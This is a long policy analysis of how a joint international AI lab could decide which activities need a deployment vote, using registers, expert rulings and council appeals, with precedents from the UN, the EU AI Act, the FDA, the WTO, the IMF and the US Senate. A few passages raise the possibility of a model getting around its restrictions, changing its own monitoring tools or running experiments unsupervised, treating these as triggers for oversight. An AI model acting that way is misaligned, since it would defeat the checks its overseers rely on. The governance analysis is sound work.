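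The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists with a general definition. Its three schedules of chemicals determine much of what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. But its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, whether or not it is on a schedule, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

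In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The attack was still illegal under the Convention's general definition of chemical weapons, but the routine checks on scheduled chemicals had not covered the agent. In 2019, the Convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents, the first time they had expanded the schedules.

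A joint lab could use its register to decide what the managers must report, and a general definition of deployment to decide what needs 67 votes. New methods would then be less likely to fall outside the deployment vote. But someone would have to apply the definition, and the main reason to have a register is to avoid disputes over definitions.

### When deciding in advance pays

The usual economic argument for deciding in advance comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. In Kaplow's terms, a rule settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard leaves some of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, and people must guess or pay for advice about how a judge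 will rule. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when similar cases come up often.

A register entry is a rule in this sense. If writing and agreeing one costs *W*, checking a case against it costs *r*, and arguing a case without it costs *s*, the entry saves effort when the number of cases *n* satisfies:

*n* > *W* / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose preparing a register entry takes 60 hours of staff and delegates' time, checking an activity against it takes 5 hours, and a full dispute takes 25. The entry saves time only if it is used for more than three cases. If such cases arise monthly and the entry remains usable for a year, the lab spends 120 hours instead of 300. But if researchers adopt a new method after two months and the entry no longer fits, the lab will have spent 70 hours on two cases that would have taken 50 hours to dispute in full.

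Both the case for registers and one of the main objections to them therefore depend on how long an entry lasts. Registers suit routine activities, such as running a standard set of safety tests on each new model. A first attempt to let a model direct a research programme is a poor candidate, because it may happen only once and the drafters know little about what could go wrong. The calculation also leaves out the harm from wrong answers. An entry written in March may permit something in May that every member would have opposed if asked.

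Kaplow also noted that standards can turn into rules as decisions set precedents. A lab could decide the first cases of a new activity individually, then add an entry to the register once similar cases begin to recur.

### What the UN's list settled

The UN's committee did most of its sorting in advance of any particular dispute, although its members remembered the recent ones well. Its 98 possible decisions fell into these groups:

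| Conclusion | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Procedural | 36 |
| Seven votes should be enough, whether or not the decision is procedural | 21 |
| The Charter or the International Court's statute already fixes the vote | 5 |
| No recommendation | 29 |
| Too broadly worded to classify | 7 |

The committee made no recommendation on some of the decisions where governments would care most about the veto: whether a threat to peace exists, when to use force, whether to expel a member and whom to recommend as Secretary-General. It left more than a third of the list unclassified, although on many of those items nobody seriously expected the permanent members to give up their veto.

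In April 1949 the General Assembly voted 43 to 6, with 2 abstentions, to recommend that the Security Council treat a list of decisions as procedural (UN General Assembly, *The problem of voting in the Security Council*, 1949). Lie sent the resolution to the Council in his *Letter dated 25 April 1949 from the Secretary-General* (1949). The list contains 35 of the committee's 36 procedural decisions. It omits a request to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which several governments had suggested as a way to settle disputes about classification.

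The Security Council did not debate the resolution, which also asked the permanent members to agree on decisions for which they would give up the veto. The United Nations record shows that they met in October and failed to agree. When the Council argued in 1950 about inviting the People's Republic of China, supporters cited the new list of procedural decisions. Opponents replied that only invitations to countries outside the Council were procedural, and China already had a seat. The list's entries on invitations mention only countries outside the Council, so they did not clearly cover a dispute over who represented a member. The list also covers subsidiary bodies, yet the Soviet Union attempted a double veto over the Laos subcommittee in 1959.

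In the 1948 committee, the American delegate warned that any list would lose much of its value if one permanent member could decide whether a matter fell within it. The committee proposed that any seven members should decide, but France and the United Kingdom would not give up the veto over whether a matter is procedural.

According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote*, Council members continued to disagree after 1949 but gradually accepted that agendas, invitations, the suspension of meetings and emergency sessions of the General Assembly were procedural. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) counts 21 procedural votes between 1990 and 2017. Eighteen of the motions passed, including 17 that would have failed if the veto had applied, because at least one permanent member voted against them.

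It's unclear how much of this the General Assembly's list achieved. The Assembly could only recommend it, and the Council had already decided many similar cases. By 1954 the Council had treated agendas, adjournments and the conduct of business as procedural without objection. The list may have helped by giving members something to cite, but repeated practice probably did more. A joint lab can expect its first register to settle the easy cases, but it may not have decades to settle the others.

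### When the lab writes its own entries

The lab's managers know more about their work than the council does, and they usually want it to proceed. If they write the register's entries, they can describe an activity so that it falls under the easier rule.

The European Union's AI Act deals with a version of this problem. Article 6 and its annexes identify high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but a provider can decide that its own system is exempt. According to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI*, grounds for exemption include performing only a narrow procedural task and improving the result of work a person has already completed. Under Article 49, a provider that exempts its system must still register it in an EU database, where regulators can find it.

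In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes that would have removed the duty to register exempt systems, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states restored the duty in May 2026. The Parliament passed the final version in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it took effect on 27 July.

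The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duty to register but weakens it. It calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but providers no longer have to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where they offer the system, as the 2024 Act required. Providers must still document their assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. But the database will no longer include the grounds, so authorities have less information when deciding which assessments to request.

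The classification rules for these uses now apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers misuse the exemption. A joint lab has far fewer activities to register than the EU has AI systems, so it could easily keep the grounds for each classification in the register. If the managers classify an experiment as ordinary because the model cannot reach the internet, B's delegate should be able to read that reason and ask an engineer to check it.

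Governments also write their own declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors check many of them. For some dual-use chemicals, governments must declare planned production before the year begins, give at least five days' notice of additional activities, and, after the year ends, report what happened. A lab could require a forecast and a final report for each entry so that the technical body can compare them.

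The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much declarations depend on inspection. Scher and colleagues note that governments have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Syria declared its chemical weapons programme in 2013, but then amended the declaration repeatedly as inspectors found gaps that might otherwise have remained. For years afterwards, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

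### Signs of a failing register

Catch-all entries are the easiest problem to spot. If a dozen unrelated projects rely on the same entry, its purpose is probably too broad. Searching for words such as "related", "appropriate" and "as needed" can also help find these entries, though a precise entry can contain such words too.

Late entries are more serious. The technical body can compare the date of each entry with the cluster's logs to see whether work began before the entry was filed. Stopping an experiment that is already running is disruptive, and the council loses much of the benefit of classifying in advance. An occasional late entry after an emergency is understandable, but if a quarter of entries are late, staff have probably learned that the council will approve whatever they have already done.

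Some problems are visible only across many entries. A team may file several projects just below the compute limit, or make a series of small approved changes that together turn a research assistant into a system that runs experiments unsupervised. Reviewers should therefore compare each renewal with the original entry as well as the latest version.

If a register has no rejected entries, the managers may be writing careful entries and dropping doubtful ones before they file, or the reviewers may not be reading what the managers file. Each quarter, the technical body could check a few randomly chosen entries against the model's actual permissions. It should also record how often members still dispute the classification of work that an entry supposedly covers. If they do so often, the entries need rewriting, even if the lab filed them all on time.

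## Rulings by a technical body

When no register entry clearly covers an activity, a technical body, a standing group of experts, could rule on it. Its members can read logs and permission settings that most delegates can't. But if the body can call an activity ordinary, it can remove the 67-vote requirement just as a council vote can. Drafters therefore need to set the number of experts required for that ruling as carefully as they set the council's thresholds.

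The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been ruling for decades on which category a product belongs to. Separate centres within the agency regulate drugs, devices and biological products, but some products, such as a syringe prefilled with a drug, combine two or more of these. A company can ask the agency's Office of Combination Products how its product is legally classified and which centre will review it. In the year to September 2024, the agency received 645 new applications for combination products but issued only 11 formal rulings on classification, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

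### Who can refer a case

The lab's managers hear about new work first, so they should be able to ask for a ruling before it starts. Any member government should be able to ask for one too, because managers have little reason to refer a case they expect to lose. In the example lab, F has only 5 of the 34 votes needed for a halt, so a referral may be its only way to get a questionable activity examined.

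F could also refer every experiment just to slow the lab down. The treaty could discourage this by making F state which rule it thinks applies, and why. The U.S. Code similarly requires companies to recommend a classification when they ask the FDA for one. The technical body could also dismiss a referral within a few days if an earlier ruling covers it.

Staff may notice changes that managers and governments miss, such as an engineer giving the model one more permission. In the 2024 financial year, the FDA's own reviewing centres and other offices asked for help with classification 70 times, while companies made 48 formal requests.

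Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally object to its decisions through the differing professional opinions programme. An employee files a written objection, and a small panel reviews it. The employee can suggest names for one of the panel's seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme to argue that new evidence about nearby faults put the reactors outside the terms of their licence. The dispute was largely about classification, namely which of the plant's earthquake standards the new data had to meet. Managers at the agency, which had let the plant keep running, rejected Peck's view in 2014 and again on appeal. Whether or not he was right, staff referrals in a joint lab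 should go directly to the technical body.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve each concern, since a channel that only records concerns can leave them unanswered. A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee who raised it stays anonymous. Anonymity may not hold in a research team of twelve, where perhaps two people knew about the change, so the lab would also need the legal protection for whistleblowers that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

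Some referrals could be automatic. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report whenever a model shows a listed capability or its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. The most cautious company framework cited in the paper uses a factor of two. A joint lab could use the same triggers to send existing classifications back to the technical body.

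### Evidence and deadlines

The FDA's *How to Write a Request for Designation (RFD)* (2011) limits a request to 15 pages and requires it to cover the product's composition, test results, proposed use and every known way in which it works. The office takes up to five business days to check that the request is complete, then has 60 days from filing to rule. If it misses that deadline, the company's own recommendation becomes the official classification. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can change that classification later only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

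All 11 rulings in the 2024 financial year met the deadline, but they took 59 days on average, with a median of 60, so the office evidently uses all the time it has. It found that 34 of that year's 48 requests contained too little information to file, and companies withdrew another five. The FDA also gives informal answers, which have no legal deadline. Their median time was shorter, at 45 days, but 10 of the 39 missed the office's own 60-day target.

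A joint lab shouldn't copy the FDA's rule that the applicant's proposed classification stands if the agency misses its deadline. If the FDA accepts the wrong classification for a product, one of its centres will usually still review the product before it goes on sale. In the lab, the classification can decide whether members get a deployment vote at all. Under the FDA's rule, managers could send the technical body more cases than it can handle and win some of them through delay. If the body misses its deadline, the activity should keep whatever classification the treaty gives it during a dispute.

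The completeness check is worth copying because it stops an applicant from starting the review period with a vague file. But a slow office can also use it to delay its ruling, and the FDA reports that many requests go through several rounds before it accepts them. A joint lab could limit such delays by requiring the technical body to list everything missing in a single reply.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI ask for much more evidence than the FDA does. Before a training run above 10²² operations, a government must give the technical body access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the operations the run will use. The body's staff read sensitive material under supervision, and the system logs their access. The body can refuse a run solely because its staff can't see enough. This rule seems right for a joint lab too, because the managers control the evidence and would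 otherwise gain by withholding it.

For a dispute over internal use, the register entry should already identify the model, its users and its permissions. The technical body would also need the job logs and the results of safety tests, including tests the model failed. Sixty days is too long for a ruling if register entries expire after 90. A lab could allow three working days to check the file and ten to rule, with one extension if a case needs new tests.

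### Reasons and precedent

The U.S. Code requires the FDA to give written reasons. A joint lab's technical body should do the same, and list the facts its ruling depends on, so that managers and members know which changes would make the ruling obsolete. If the body calls the model's experiments ordinary because a person approves every large job, the ruling should lapse when the lab stops requiring that approval.

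The FDA handles mistakes and new facts separately. A company that thinks the office ruled wrongly has 15 days to ask for reconsideration, and the office must answer within another 15 days. The company's submission can be at most five pages and can't include new information. A company with new data has to file a new request for a ruling. This stops an applicant from holding back its best evidence until it has seen the first ruling.

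Published rulings also help other applicants. According to the FDA's *RFD Jurisdictional Decisions*, publication should make decisions more predictable and reduce the need for formal requests. But the agency ordinarily posts a letter, with the trade secrets removed, only after approving or clearing the product, and the product may have changed by then, as the FDA's *Redacted Decision Letters* acknowledges. A joint lab has only a few member governments to inform, so it could show them each ruling immediately, under the same secrecy rules as its other documents.

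Precedents will probably become outdated faster in an AI lab than at the FDA. A ruling that one model's experiments are ordinary depends partly on that model's capabilities, and its successor might do far more with the same permissions. The technical body could follow its earlier rulings when they concern the same model, explaining any departure, and treat them only as guidance for a new model.

### Facts, estimates and standards

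The main design choice is how much the technical body decides. It could establish only the facts, such as who uses the model and with what permissions, and leave the council to decide which vote applies, or it could decide both.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, draw a similar line in a mathematical model of how people affected by an AI agent might govern it. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and if support is broad enough, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power. The chips then supply evidence of which model ran, how much compute it used and whether it stayed inside its sandbox. An auditor or a court-like process has to decide whether the agent caused harm, because that is a question of meaning that can't be settled with evidence from the chips. Anyone who disputes the finding can challenge it and appeal to a slower,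 more trusted process.

Chandra and colleagues think this works where the outcome is easy to check, such as whether an electricity grid kept running, but works badly where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm. In their model, no amount of support can authorise an agent outside a certified safety limit, and the certificate comes from outside the mechanism.

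A joint lab can't leave that certificate to somebody else. Its members fight over classification mainly because they disagree about how dangerous an activity is, and they need an answer before it starts. The split between facts and meaning also turns out to be too simple for the job, because a judgement of risk combines a forecast with a view about how much risk is acceptable:

| Question about the model's experiments | Evidence | Who should answer |
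|---|---|---|
| Which model is running, and how much compute has it used? | File hash, chip records | Technical body |
| Can it start jobs without a person's approval? | Permission settings, a live test | Technical body |
| Could it get around its restrictions? | Safety tests and expert judgement | Technical body, stating its uncertainty |
| How much will it speed up work on the next model? | A forecast | Technical body, giving a range |
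| How much risk or speed-up should require 67 votes? | None that could settle it | Governments, in the treaty |

Suppose the treaty counts internal use as a deployment if it is likely to at least double the pace of the lab's research. Nine experts agree on every log entry, but four expect the pace to double and five don't. If the technical body only reports this, the council has to decide what to do with the split. If the body rules on the category itself, whether the 65 votes held by A, D, E and F are enough depends on one expert's forecast.

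The FDA has run into both difficulties. In one informal case, it couldn't classify an investigational product because the answer depended on the results of the investigation. It also classified imaging agents made by Genus Medical Technologies as drugs because they fit the legal definition of a drug, while accepting that they seemed to fit the narrower definition of a device too. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA couldn't choose between the two. The FDA's scientific expertise was of little help because the disagreement was about what the law meant.

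However, if the technical body rules only on facts and it takes 67 votes to call an activity ordinary, B and C can use their 35 votes to insist that harmless experiments are a deployment, whatever the experts find. A body that also rules on the category could stop them. The best compromise is probably to base as many definitions as possible on checkable facts and let the body apply those. Where a definition depends on risk, the body should publish its risk estimate and let the council decide the category.

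### Presumptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold reduces the need to argue about risk in every case.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If the arguments aren't good enough, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

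The European Commission can also designate models that don't meet the compute threshold, using criteria such as model size and the number of registered users. For models that power AI agents, the Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new and detailed reasons.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation but can't make one. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and have the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to process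 the alert, and closes it if it decides not to act, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

A joint lab could write similar presumptions about a model's permissions. Internal use might count as a deployment if the model can start large jobs without a person's approval, change its own monitoring tools or reach outside systems. The technical body could check each of these directly, and managers who thought a case was harmless would have to prove it. Under MIRI's draft, one presumption can't be rebutted. AI development that breaks the training limits and lacks the technical body's authorisation is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

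Presumptions reduce the number of cases in which experts have to forecast anything, and they put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The drafters still have to judge risk when they choose the trigger, and so does whoever hears the rebuttal.

### The veto over MIRI's technical body

In MIRI's draft, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which can either tighten or loosen control. If China vetoes an exemption for an American training run, the run stays banned. But if China vetoes an order to pause one of its own runs, the run continues even though the technical body has seen something worrying. The draft doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the second veto seems to defeat the purpose of the pause.

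A joint lab could avoid this by letting any one member veto a ruling only if it loosens control. B could then block a ruling that the model's experiments are ordinary, but A couldn't block a ruling that they are a deployment. This would protect B more than the 67-vote rule does, since B has only 20 votes. It would also let F, with 5 votes, keep every disputed activity under the deployment vote, which is probably too much power for one of six members.

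### Experts who vote like their governments

Governments that name the experts may expect them to vote as instructed. Suppose the example lab's technical body has nine seats. A fills three, B two, and C, D, E and F one each. If the experts follow their governments, supporters of an activity can get it labelled ordinary by the technical body and then approve it with 51 votes in the council:

| Experts needed to call an activity ordinary | Smallest group of members that can do it and approve the activity | Council votes |
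|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | A, D and F | 55 |
| 6 of 9 | B, C, D, E and F | 60 |
| 7 of 9 | A, B, D and F | 75 |

If a simple majority of five experts can decide, the effective threshold falls from 67 council votes to 55. The technical body is still an easier route than the deployment vote if six of the nine experts must agree, because seats don't match votes exactly. It stops being easier when seven must agree. If managers can approve ordinary work alone, the five-expert rule is weaker still, because B, D, E and F can supply five experts while holding only 45 council votes.

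One reply is that experts can be more independent than this. Members of the EU's scientific panel can't take instructions and must publish a declaration of interests, and no country can have more than three of the 60. The Commission chooses which members work on each task, in consultation with the panel's chair, according to SpringLex's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*, but members can decide for themselves to prepare an alert. Similar rules would help a joint lab, though an engineer on leave from a national laboratory will still want a job to return to. Drafters can't know in advance how independent the experts will be, so they should set the threshold to allow for experts who aren't independent at all.

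### Dependence on the lab for information

The technical body sees mostly what the lab gives it. Managers could leave out a failed test or describe a permission misleadingly, and the experts might then rule on an activity that differs from the real one.

Hardware can provide some independent evidence. Chandra and colleagues cite prototypes that can attest which model ran on a chip and how much compute it used, without relying on the operator's account. But they warn that chips can attest only quantities they can measure. A chip can't show why a team ran a job or whether the results will help train a successor.

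In MIRI's draft, the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and inspectors work at the training facility. The EU's panel has less access. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse. A joint lab's experts should be able to read the logs directly and interview staff without a manager present, since they may need evidence that managers would rather not provide.

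### Empty seats

Parties that dislike a technical body's rulings can stop it from working by refusing to fill its seats. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Every government in the organisation must accept each appointment, and the United States began blocking all appointments in 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. The seats were still empty in 2025, although 130 governments had repeatedly proposed filling them.

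A government that loses the first stage of a trade dispute can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, but the agreement binds only the governments that join.

The American complaints are relevant to anyone drafting a technical body's mandate. The United States objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, reviewed findings of fact that the treaty left to others, and treated its own rulings as binding precedent. It also objected when members finished cases after their terms had ended, which the body's working procedures allowed but the treaty didn't mention. Clear rules on these points would have left fewer grounds for the blockage, though they might not have prevented it.

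MIRI's technical body would be vulnerable in the same way. Its director-general serves a four-year term and needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could leave the post vacant. The council's members also fund the budget and set it by consensus.

Seats on a technical body can stay empty even when nobody is trying to obstruct it. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission planned to rely on its scientific panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before the Commission gained full powers to investigate. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so no panel existed to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

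If each appointment needs 67 votes in the council, the experts depend less on any one government, but 34 votes can keep a seat empty. A joint lab's treaty could let experts stay in office until their successors arrive, and name an outside official to fill any seat the council leaves vacant for 60 days. Arbitration agreements often use an outside appointing authority in this way. Letting each government fill its own seats would also keep a minority from blocking every appointment, but it would make the experts more dependent on their governments.

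Even with these safeguards, the technical body may sometimes be unable to rule. Members who benefit from the interim classification will then have a reason to keep the body from ruling. These members will be the work's supporters if disputed activities count as ordinary in the interim, and its opponents if they count as deployments.

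## Appeal to the council

A government that loses before the technical body will want to appeal to the council. A treaty could forbid appeals, but the governments that fund a lab are unlikely to accept that. If the treaty allows appeals, the rules for them determine how much authority the technical body's ruling has.

### Who should have the last word

If the experiments go badly, voters will blame their ministers, and they can't vote out a panel of experts. Governments also have a better claim than the experts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

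An appeal may also protect the experts. Governments in the World Trade Organization could reject an Appellate Body ruling only by consensus, including the government that had won the case. The United States had no realistic way to overturn rulings, so it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body instead.

The leading state might also refuse to join a lab whose experts can bind it. Forethought limits other countries' influence partly to make its plan more feasible. Its *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note based on about 20 hours of work, gives two examples. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, lacked weighted votes and failed to get the United States to join. Intelsat succeeded. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it was willing to trade some control for the good publicity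 of an international project. Forethought doesn't discuss appeals against experts, but the same argument applies to them. A state that could develop AGI by itself gives up more by joining than its partners do, and it may not let nine engineers decide how it uses its own models.

The argument against a political appeal is that it can return the decision to the members the deployment vote was meant to restrain. If 51 votes can overturn a ruling that the experiments are a deployment, members A, D, E and F can reclassify the experiments with their 65 votes, just as they could in a direct vote on classification.

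B and C also have to decide whether to join. If the leading state and a few allies can reclassify a deployment on appeal, the other members don't have the influence they joined to get. So the feasibility argument supports letting governments overrule the experts, but it doesn't show that a simple majority of governments should be enough.

### Filing an appeal

The simplest rule would let any member appeal, but F, with 5 votes, could then challenge every ruling and fill the council's meetings with cases it has no hope of winning. If filing an appeal requires 15 votes, A, B and C can each file alone, and any two of D, E and F can file together. A requirement of 34 votes would be too high, because B could not appeal without C even when the experts had made a plain mistake about work in B's own data centre.

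Whether the lab's managers should be able to appeal is harder to decide. They understand the work best, but if they can appeal on their own, they can keep bringing a project back to the council even when no government cares enough to sponsor it. Requiring them to find a government sponsor seems reasonable.

The deadline for appeals should be short. The IMF gives members three months to appeal against an interpretation of its treaty, but a register entry in a joint lab might last only about that long, so the experiments could be over before the appeal began. Ten days to file and another fourteen for the council to vote would fit the lab's work better. The ten days should start when each government receives the ruling with its reasons. Otherwise, managers could use up the filing period by circulating the ruling late.

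### Deciding afresh or correcting clear errors

The council could decide the classification from scratch, or it could overturn a ruling only for a clear error, such as misreading the model's permissions or ignoring part of the treaty's definition. Suppose the experts have ruled that the experiments are a deployment. D and E disagree, but they accept that a sensible person could read the treaty that way. If the council decides from scratch, D and E vote with A and F, and their 65 votes overturn the ruling. If the council corrects only clear errors, D and E should vote to uphold the ruling. That leaves A and F with 45 votes, too few to overturn it even if a simple majority were enough.

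But this works only if D and E follow the standard, and nobody can make them. A higher court may correct a judge who ignores the standard of review, but a delegate who ignores it is probably following instructions from home. The treaty could require appellants to name the error in writing and let a small legal panel reject appeals that don't name one. That would stop some weak appeals, but the panel would become another body that members might try to control.

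American appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on facts and decide questions of law for themselves. A joint lab's council could likewise interpret the treaty's definitions itself, but either accept the technical body's findings of fact or send the case back for another test. The council shouldn't be able to vote that a model lacks internet access when the logs show otherwise.

### How many votes overturn a ruling

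The appeal rules can let a ruling stand unless enough members vote to overturn it, or they can require enough votes to uphold it. As with strict and permissive defaults, the choice matters when members abstain. Suppose the technical body has called the experiments ordinary, A and D (50 votes) agree, B and C (35) disagree, and E and F abstain. The ruling stands if overturning it takes 51 votes, but falls one vote short if upholding it takes 51.

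The second rule weakens strict rulings as much as lenient ones, so it is less cautious than it sounds. If the experts had called the experiments a deployment, B and C would have needed 51 votes to keep that ruling in force. Drafters who want caution should require a vote to uphold a ruling only when it classifies an activity as ordinary.

The override threshold matters even more. To protect the deployment vote, it should take 67 votes to overturn a ruling that an activity is a deployment, for the same reason that it should take 67 to call one ordinary in a direct vote. The drafters must then decide how many votes overturn a ruling in the other direction. If every member votes, the choice determines when the experts matter:

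| Votes needed to overturn an "ordinary" ruling | Support the activity needs for that ruling to survive | Support at which the experts' ruling decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 67 or more | Never |
| 51 | 50 or more | 50 to 66 |
| 67 | 34 or more | 34 to 66 |

With a threshold of 34, B and C can overturn any ruling that the experiments are ordinary. This protects their position but makes the technical body an adviser, because the label ends up the same whatever the body decides. The experts can still persuade delegates, and their ruling still counts when members abstain.

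With a threshold of 51, the panel's ruling is final for an activity with 65 votes behind it. B and C can no longer insist that harmless work is a deployment, but a panel that favours A could let a deployment through with a simple majority. This risk seems acceptable if seven of the nine experts must agree before they call an activity ordinary, but not if five are enough. A threshold of 67 adds little unless the lab's managers can approve ordinary work without the council. In that case, work could continue even with 66 votes against the "ordinary" label.

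Thresholds can also fall over time. According to Forethought, important decisions at Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European votes. A falling threshold prevents deadlock, but it rewards members who can wait. If a joint lab's override fell from 67 votes to 60 after two months, A, D, E and F could secure it by waiting.

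### Members with an interest in the result

Suppose the experiments would run on chips from a company in A, under a contract that A's government negotiated. B argues that A shouldn't vote on the appeal. If a simple majority of the remaining votes decides, this changes the result:

| Members excluded | Votes to overturn a "deployment" ruling | Result by simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 of 100 | Overturned |
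| A | 25 of 60 | Stands |
| A and B | 25 of 40 | Overturned |

Member A could get member B excluded from the vote by pointing out that B is developing a rival model at home and would benefit from any delay. Nearly every member of a joint lab has some interest like this, so a broad exclusion rule would start a second dispute about who may vote on the first. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but members have rarely applied the rule.

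A narrow rule is easier to defend. It could exclude a government from voting only if one of its own ministries or state companies had asked to use the model. Governments with other interests could declare them and still vote. The thresholds would have to become shares of the remaining votes, because the other five members could never reach 67 without A.

Even the narrow rule is hard to reconcile with the feasibility argument, because the leading state is the member most likely to lose its vote. Excluding A matters less if an override requires two-thirds of the votes. The ruling then stands in all three rows of the table, since 25 of 40 votes is still only 62.5%.

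### The IMF's unused committee

The International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes mainly by the size of their economies, much as a joint lab might weight votes by contribution. Article XXIX of the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) sends disputes about the treaty's meaning to the Executive Board, which runs the organisation's daily business. Any member can then take the question to the Board of Governors, where finance ministers and central bankers sit.

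A Committee on Interpretation considers the question first, with one vote per member instead of the usual weighted votes. Its decision counts as the Governors' decision unless they reject it by 85% of the total voting power. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block a rejection by itself, but it needs nearly everyone else's support to overturn a decision.

Nobody seems to have tested this in practice. The IMF made ten formal interpretations, the last in 1959, and only one of those questions went on to the Governors. The committee and the 85% rule were added by an amendment that took effect in 1969. Before then, a member could appeal at any time, and the Governors decided by their ordinary voting rules.

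Disputes about the treaty continued after 1959. Developing countries clashed with the IMF in the 1960s and 1970s, but they didn't ask for formal interpretations, perhaps because they expected to lose. The Executive Board and the staff settled most questions of meaning informally, in the course of other decisions, and no member contested their right to do so. Governments seem to have preferred answers they could revise later over a ruling that was almost impossible to reverse.

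The IMF is weak evidence that powerful states will accept a binding appeal. The United States agreed to one, but the committee would consist of governors rather than independent experts, and it has never ruled against anybody. The committee's equal votes would also cause problems in a joint lab. If the example lab sent appeals to a committee of its six members with one vote each, A, D, E and F would win by four votes to two and could call their experiments ordinary. B and C would need 85 votes to reverse that but have 35.

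### Sixty votes to overrule the chair

The US Senate provides more evidence, because its majority regularly wants to reclassify provisions as budget matters. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before they can pass, but reconciliation bills, which deal with the budget, can pass with a simple majority. The majority party would therefore like to put as much as it can into them. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions that don't belong.

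The senator presiding over the debate rules on the objection, usually on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan expert in procedure. *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a simple majority can usually overturn such rulings, but that for most budget objections it takes three fifths of all senators. A party with 53 seats therefore can't overturn a Byrd rule decision without votes from its opponents.

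The rule does restrain majorities. Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* reports action under it on 19 of 23 reconciliation bills since 1985. In 2026 the parliamentarian found that money for a White House ballroom broke the rule, and the finding helped stall that year's bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate moves reconciliation 2.0 to the floor for debate after stalled negotiations* (2026).

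But a high override threshold makes the first ruling hard to overturn, even when it favors the majority. In June 2025 Republicans used a reconciliation bill to extend the 2017 tax cuts. Democrats objected that this would add to deficits in later years, which the Byrd rule restricts. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Budget Committee, measured the cost against a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Hill reported that Bill Hagerty, the Republican presiding, said he had to rely on the committee's figures and would sustain no budget objection unless Graham identified a violation.

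The Democrats appealed, which required 60 votes to succeed, and lost two votes by 53 to 47 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). In the debate, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the figures fake math (Congressional Record, 2025). Graham replied that nobody was overruling the parliamentarian, because she had said that the baseline was up to him. He also cited a Democratic chairman who had changed the baseline for a farm bill in 2008. Whether or not the baseline was sound, one of the bill's sponsors had supplied it, and it decided whether the bill followed the rules. A joint lab would have the same problem if its technical body had to accept the managers' own estimate of how much a model speeds up research.

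### California's waivers become rules

A month earlier, the Senate had reclassified three waivers as "rules" by simple majority. The waivers allowed California to set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal government's, and one let the state end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. Republicans wanted to repeal them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress repeal a recent rule made by a federal agency. The Senate can pass such a repeal without the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate.

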